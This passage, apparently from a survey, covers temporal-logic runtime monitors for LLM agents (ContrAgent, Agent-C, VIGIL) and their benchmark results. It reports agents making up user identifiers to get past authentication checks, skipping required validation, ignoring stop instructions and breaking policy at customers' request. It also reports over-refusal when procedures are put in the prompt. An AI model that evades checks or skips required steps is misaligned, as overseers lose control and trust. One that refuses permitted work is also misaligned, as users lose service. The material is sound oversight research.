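The method works only if the assistant can continue without the result of the delayed action and the monitor controls the trigger. The first condition fails if the receipt has to include a transaction number from the bank. The second fails for G(request → F answer), because the monitor can't hold back a user's question. It could insert a reply such as "I couldn't finish this", which satisfies the formula if any reply counts as an answer, but it can't insert a correct answer unless it can work one out.

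ContrAgent can also prompt an agent to take a required action. If a rule has the form G(trigger → X tool), ContrAgent responds to the trigger by telling the agent to call that tool next, and it rejects any other call. The rule is a safety property with a deadline of one action. If the agent makes no further calls, the session ends with the rule unsatisfied.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

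A log that is still growing can violate a formula now and satisfy it later. Like earlier work on monitoring, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision* therefore uses four verdicts:

- Permanently satisfied: the log and all its finite continuations satisfy the formula.
- Currently satisfied: the log satisfies the formula, but some continuation violates it.
- Currently violated: the log violates the formula, but some continuation satisfies it.
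- Permanently violated: the log and all its finite continuations violate the formula.

On the assistant's nine-step trace, with LTLf for the log so far, four requirements get these verdicts:

| Formula | After steps 1–2 | After step 3 | After steps 4–6 | After step 7 | After steps 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F answer | Currently violated | Permanently satisfied | Permanently satisfied | Permanently satisfied | Permanently satisfied |
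| G(request → F answer) | Currently violated | Currently satisfied | Currently violated | Currently violated | Currently violated |
| G(request → F≤3 answer) | Currently violated | Currently satisfied | Currently violated | Permanently violated | Permanently violated |
| G(search → ¬O stop) | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Permanently violated |

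Only a permanent violation justifies blocking an action. If a monitor blocked actions whenever a formula was currently violated, it would block reading the invoices at step 2, before the assistant could answer the question from step 1.

ContrAgent tracks these verdicts by rewriting each formula after every event into what the rest of the run must satisfy. It reports a permanent violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false". This never raises a false alarm about the formula, but it can report a violation late. For example, the remaining formula might be F halted ∧ G ¬halted, which no run can satisfy even though it hasn't simplified to "false".

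### A pending obligation at the end of a session

The second formula in the table, G(request → F answer), has no permanent verdict while the session is running. The user's second request is still unanswered, but this becomes a final violation only if the session ends without an answer.

If an obligation is still open when a session is about to end, ContrAgent sends the agent a reminder to act. If the agent doesn't act, the contract fails. This works well for an agent that has refunded a customer and forgotten to send a confirmation. In the firm's trace, though, the supervisor has already issued the stop signal, so the reminder would prompt the assistant to keep working when it should have stopped.

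The firm's revised formula avoids this:

G(request → F(answer ∨ O stop)).

The requirement is currently violated at steps 4 to 6, as before. When the signal arrives at step 7, the requirement becomes permanently satisfied, because O stop stays true from then on and satisfies every past and future request. ContrAgent would have no reason to send a reminder.

### Learning to satisfy a formula

Training an agent to satisfy a formula faces a stricter limit than monitoring whether it does. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) asked when an algorithm that learns by trial and error can guarantee that, after a limited number of trials, its chosen behavior is probably close to the best possible. The number of trials may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.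 They proved that this guarantee is possible exactly when the formula is always decided within a fixed number of steps that can be worked out from the formula.

To see why, suppose the assistant can order paper through either of two websites. Most attempts do nothing, but each has a small probability p of getting the order accepted on one website, or of locking the firm's account forever on the other. The assistant doesn't know which website is which. If it keeps trying, the right website satisfies F accepted with probability 1, and the wrong one never does. The two look identical until one of the rare events occurs. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough to tell them apart.

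A limit of 100 attempts removes the difficulty. If p is tiny, neither website is likely to accept the order within 100 attempts, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. If p is larger, a manageable number of trials is enough to detect the difference.

Being a safety property isn't enough for this guarantee. A violation of G ¬leak shows up after finitely many steps, but no fixed number of clean steps ensures that a run will stay clean. G(request → F≤k answer) also lacks the guarantee, despite its deadline of k steps, because new requests can keep arriving. Both formulas become learnable in this sense if every session has a maximum length.

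### Agent-C

Three recent systems give an idea of how well monitoring works in practice. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the language model is writing it. Its specification language has five main forms:

| Form | Requirement | Nearest LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(a, c) | Every call to a satisfies condition c. | G(a → c) |
| Exists(a, c) | Some call to a satisfies c. | F(a ∧ c) |
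| Before(a, b) | Every call to a has an earlier call to b. | G(a → Y O b) |
| After(a, b) | Every call to a has a later call to b. | G(a → X F b) |
| Seq(a, b) | A call to a occurs, and later a call to b. | F(a ∧ X F b) |

The last three forms can also compare the two calls' details. For instance, a rule can let an agent retrieve an order only if an earlier call successfully looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order. Rules can use data from the tools' databases too, for example to restrict a refund to the original payment method or a gift card.

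When the model proposes a call, Agent-C uses a logic solver to check whether the log, with that call added, can still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule. If it can't, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model try again. If the model's internal probabilities are available, Agent-C can discard just the faulty call and resume from there, but otherwise it has to prompt the model again.

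The tests used τ-bench, which simulates customer service with a second language model as the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, which applies handwritten rules when a particular action comes up, and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against the written policy. These are the percentages of tasks with no violation, and of tasks that the agent also completed:

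| Model | Safeguard | Retail, compliant | Retail, compliant and complete | Airline, compliant | Airline, compliant and complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
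| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |

The perfect compliance follows from the design, provided that the encoded rules match the policy. The completion rates are more informative, because they could have fallen but mostly rose. For each setting, Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated the policy by doing what the customer wanted in 29% of the retail cases. With Agent-C, it never did. Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time on an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

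Agent-C doesn't enforce liveness, although After can state a response requirement. Suppose every opened file must later be closed. A log with an open file always has an acceptable continuation, so Agent-C never rejects a call because a file is still open. If the model tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C ends the run in an error state, and its proof of compliance covers only runs that end in the safe state. In terms of Alpern and Schneider's theorem, Agent-C enforces only the safety part of the specification, by rejecting beginnings that have no acceptable continuation.

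### VIGIL

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. Skills often come with rules in English that nothing enforces. In one recorded run, an agent processing video from a car estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to pick out moving objects. The rules required it to validate the estimate first, but it didn't. The final output still passed its format check, and no single call looked wrong.

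The VIGIL monitor uses a language model to translate a skill's rules into a small policy language, then uses a logic solver to check the translated rules against the log. The language's forms include absence, precedence, response, and response within a set number of events. A variable can tie two events to the same item, so if a rule requires validating the motion estimate, for example, validating the final output doesn't satisfy it.

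Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled, 72 with violations and 80 without:

| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge of the whole log | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which allows or denies each call | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The set is weighted toward rules like the one about validation, which depend on earlier events. On two other benchmarks, where the violation is usually visible in a single action, VIGIL's lead over the next best system nearly disappeared. The researchers also left out runs whose rules or logs were too ambiguous to label, but a monitor in real use can't skip such runs.

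VIGIL's mistakes came from gaps in the log and errors in the translation. In one run, a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. Neither step appeared in the log because both happened inside the script. In another run, a rule restricted bulk calendar changes, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved one meeting.

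VIGIL also examined 216 runs of skills that companies and developers had published. It raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34. In one, a Databricks skill told the agent to stop if a program was missing or out of date, but the agent carried on after the version check failed. In another, NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. Li and colleagues call this a missing liveness specification, but a retry limit would be a safety property, since the first resubmission beyond the limit is a violation.

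VIGIL can block a forbidden action or one whose precondition is false, but it checks response requirements only when the run ends. It therefore detects missing responses but doesn't make the agent produce them. Li and colleagues call all their requirement forms safety properties, but a response requirement without a deadline isn't one by Alpern and Schneider's definition. The tests measured detection in recorded or simulated runs, so they don't show what agents would have done after a blocked call.

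### ContrAgent

ContrAgent's rules are assume-guarantee contracts in LTLf. Their propositions are simple tests that software can evaluate without a model, such as "the agent called this tool" or "the refund is at most 42 dollars". ContrAgent can use the same contract to block calls during a run or to grade a finished log.

The live test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The written procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the average percentages were:

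| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 32 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| Second model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse too often, especially when there were many rules. With ten or more rules, it completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while the completion rate under ContrAgent never fell below 77%. With a weaker model as the agent, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks under ContrAgent (68%) because a monitor can't make an agent more capable.

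Grading finished logs revealed many rule violations that a check of the final result can miss. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area, but never without breaking at least one rule. Most of these violations involved one minor rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule is excluded, Claude 3.7 completed 19% to 59% of tasks in all four attempts without a violation.

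ContrAgent does more to support liveness requirements than the other two systems, because it reminds the agent of open obligations before the session ends. But it can't make the agent fulfill them, so it doesn't enforce response requirements either.

### Blocked actions and finished tasks

In a study by Dantas and colleagues on τ-bench, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They call this the verifier tax. The finding comes from one study and needs replication, and the survey rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as "very low", its lowest rating.

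The two numbers are compatible because they measure different things. To complete a task safely, a run has to satisfy

G ¬unsafe ∧ F done.

The first part, G ¬unsafe, is a safety property that a single unsafe action violates, so a monitor that blocks a high percentage of unsafe actions doesn't guarantee even this part. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions and the monitor blocks each with an independent probability of 94%, it blocks all ten only about 54% of the time.

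The second part is a liveness property. Blocking a step doesn't bring the task closer to completion, so the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish. In the study, agents often found another unsafe way instead. Some made up user identifiers to get past the authentication check. A rule that requires only a call to the authentication tool can't stop this, but Agent-C's rule also requires the lookup to succeed and return the order's owner.

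Agent-C's results on the same benchmark suggest that such a low rate is avoidable. Agents using it completed between 35% and 80% of ordinary tasks without a violation. Dantas and colleagues attribute its higher completion rates to the fact that it replaces a rejected call with a permitted one, while other monitors only block the call. The language model still has to generate the replacement, and on the airline tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke no rules under Agent-C but completed fewer than half of the tasks.
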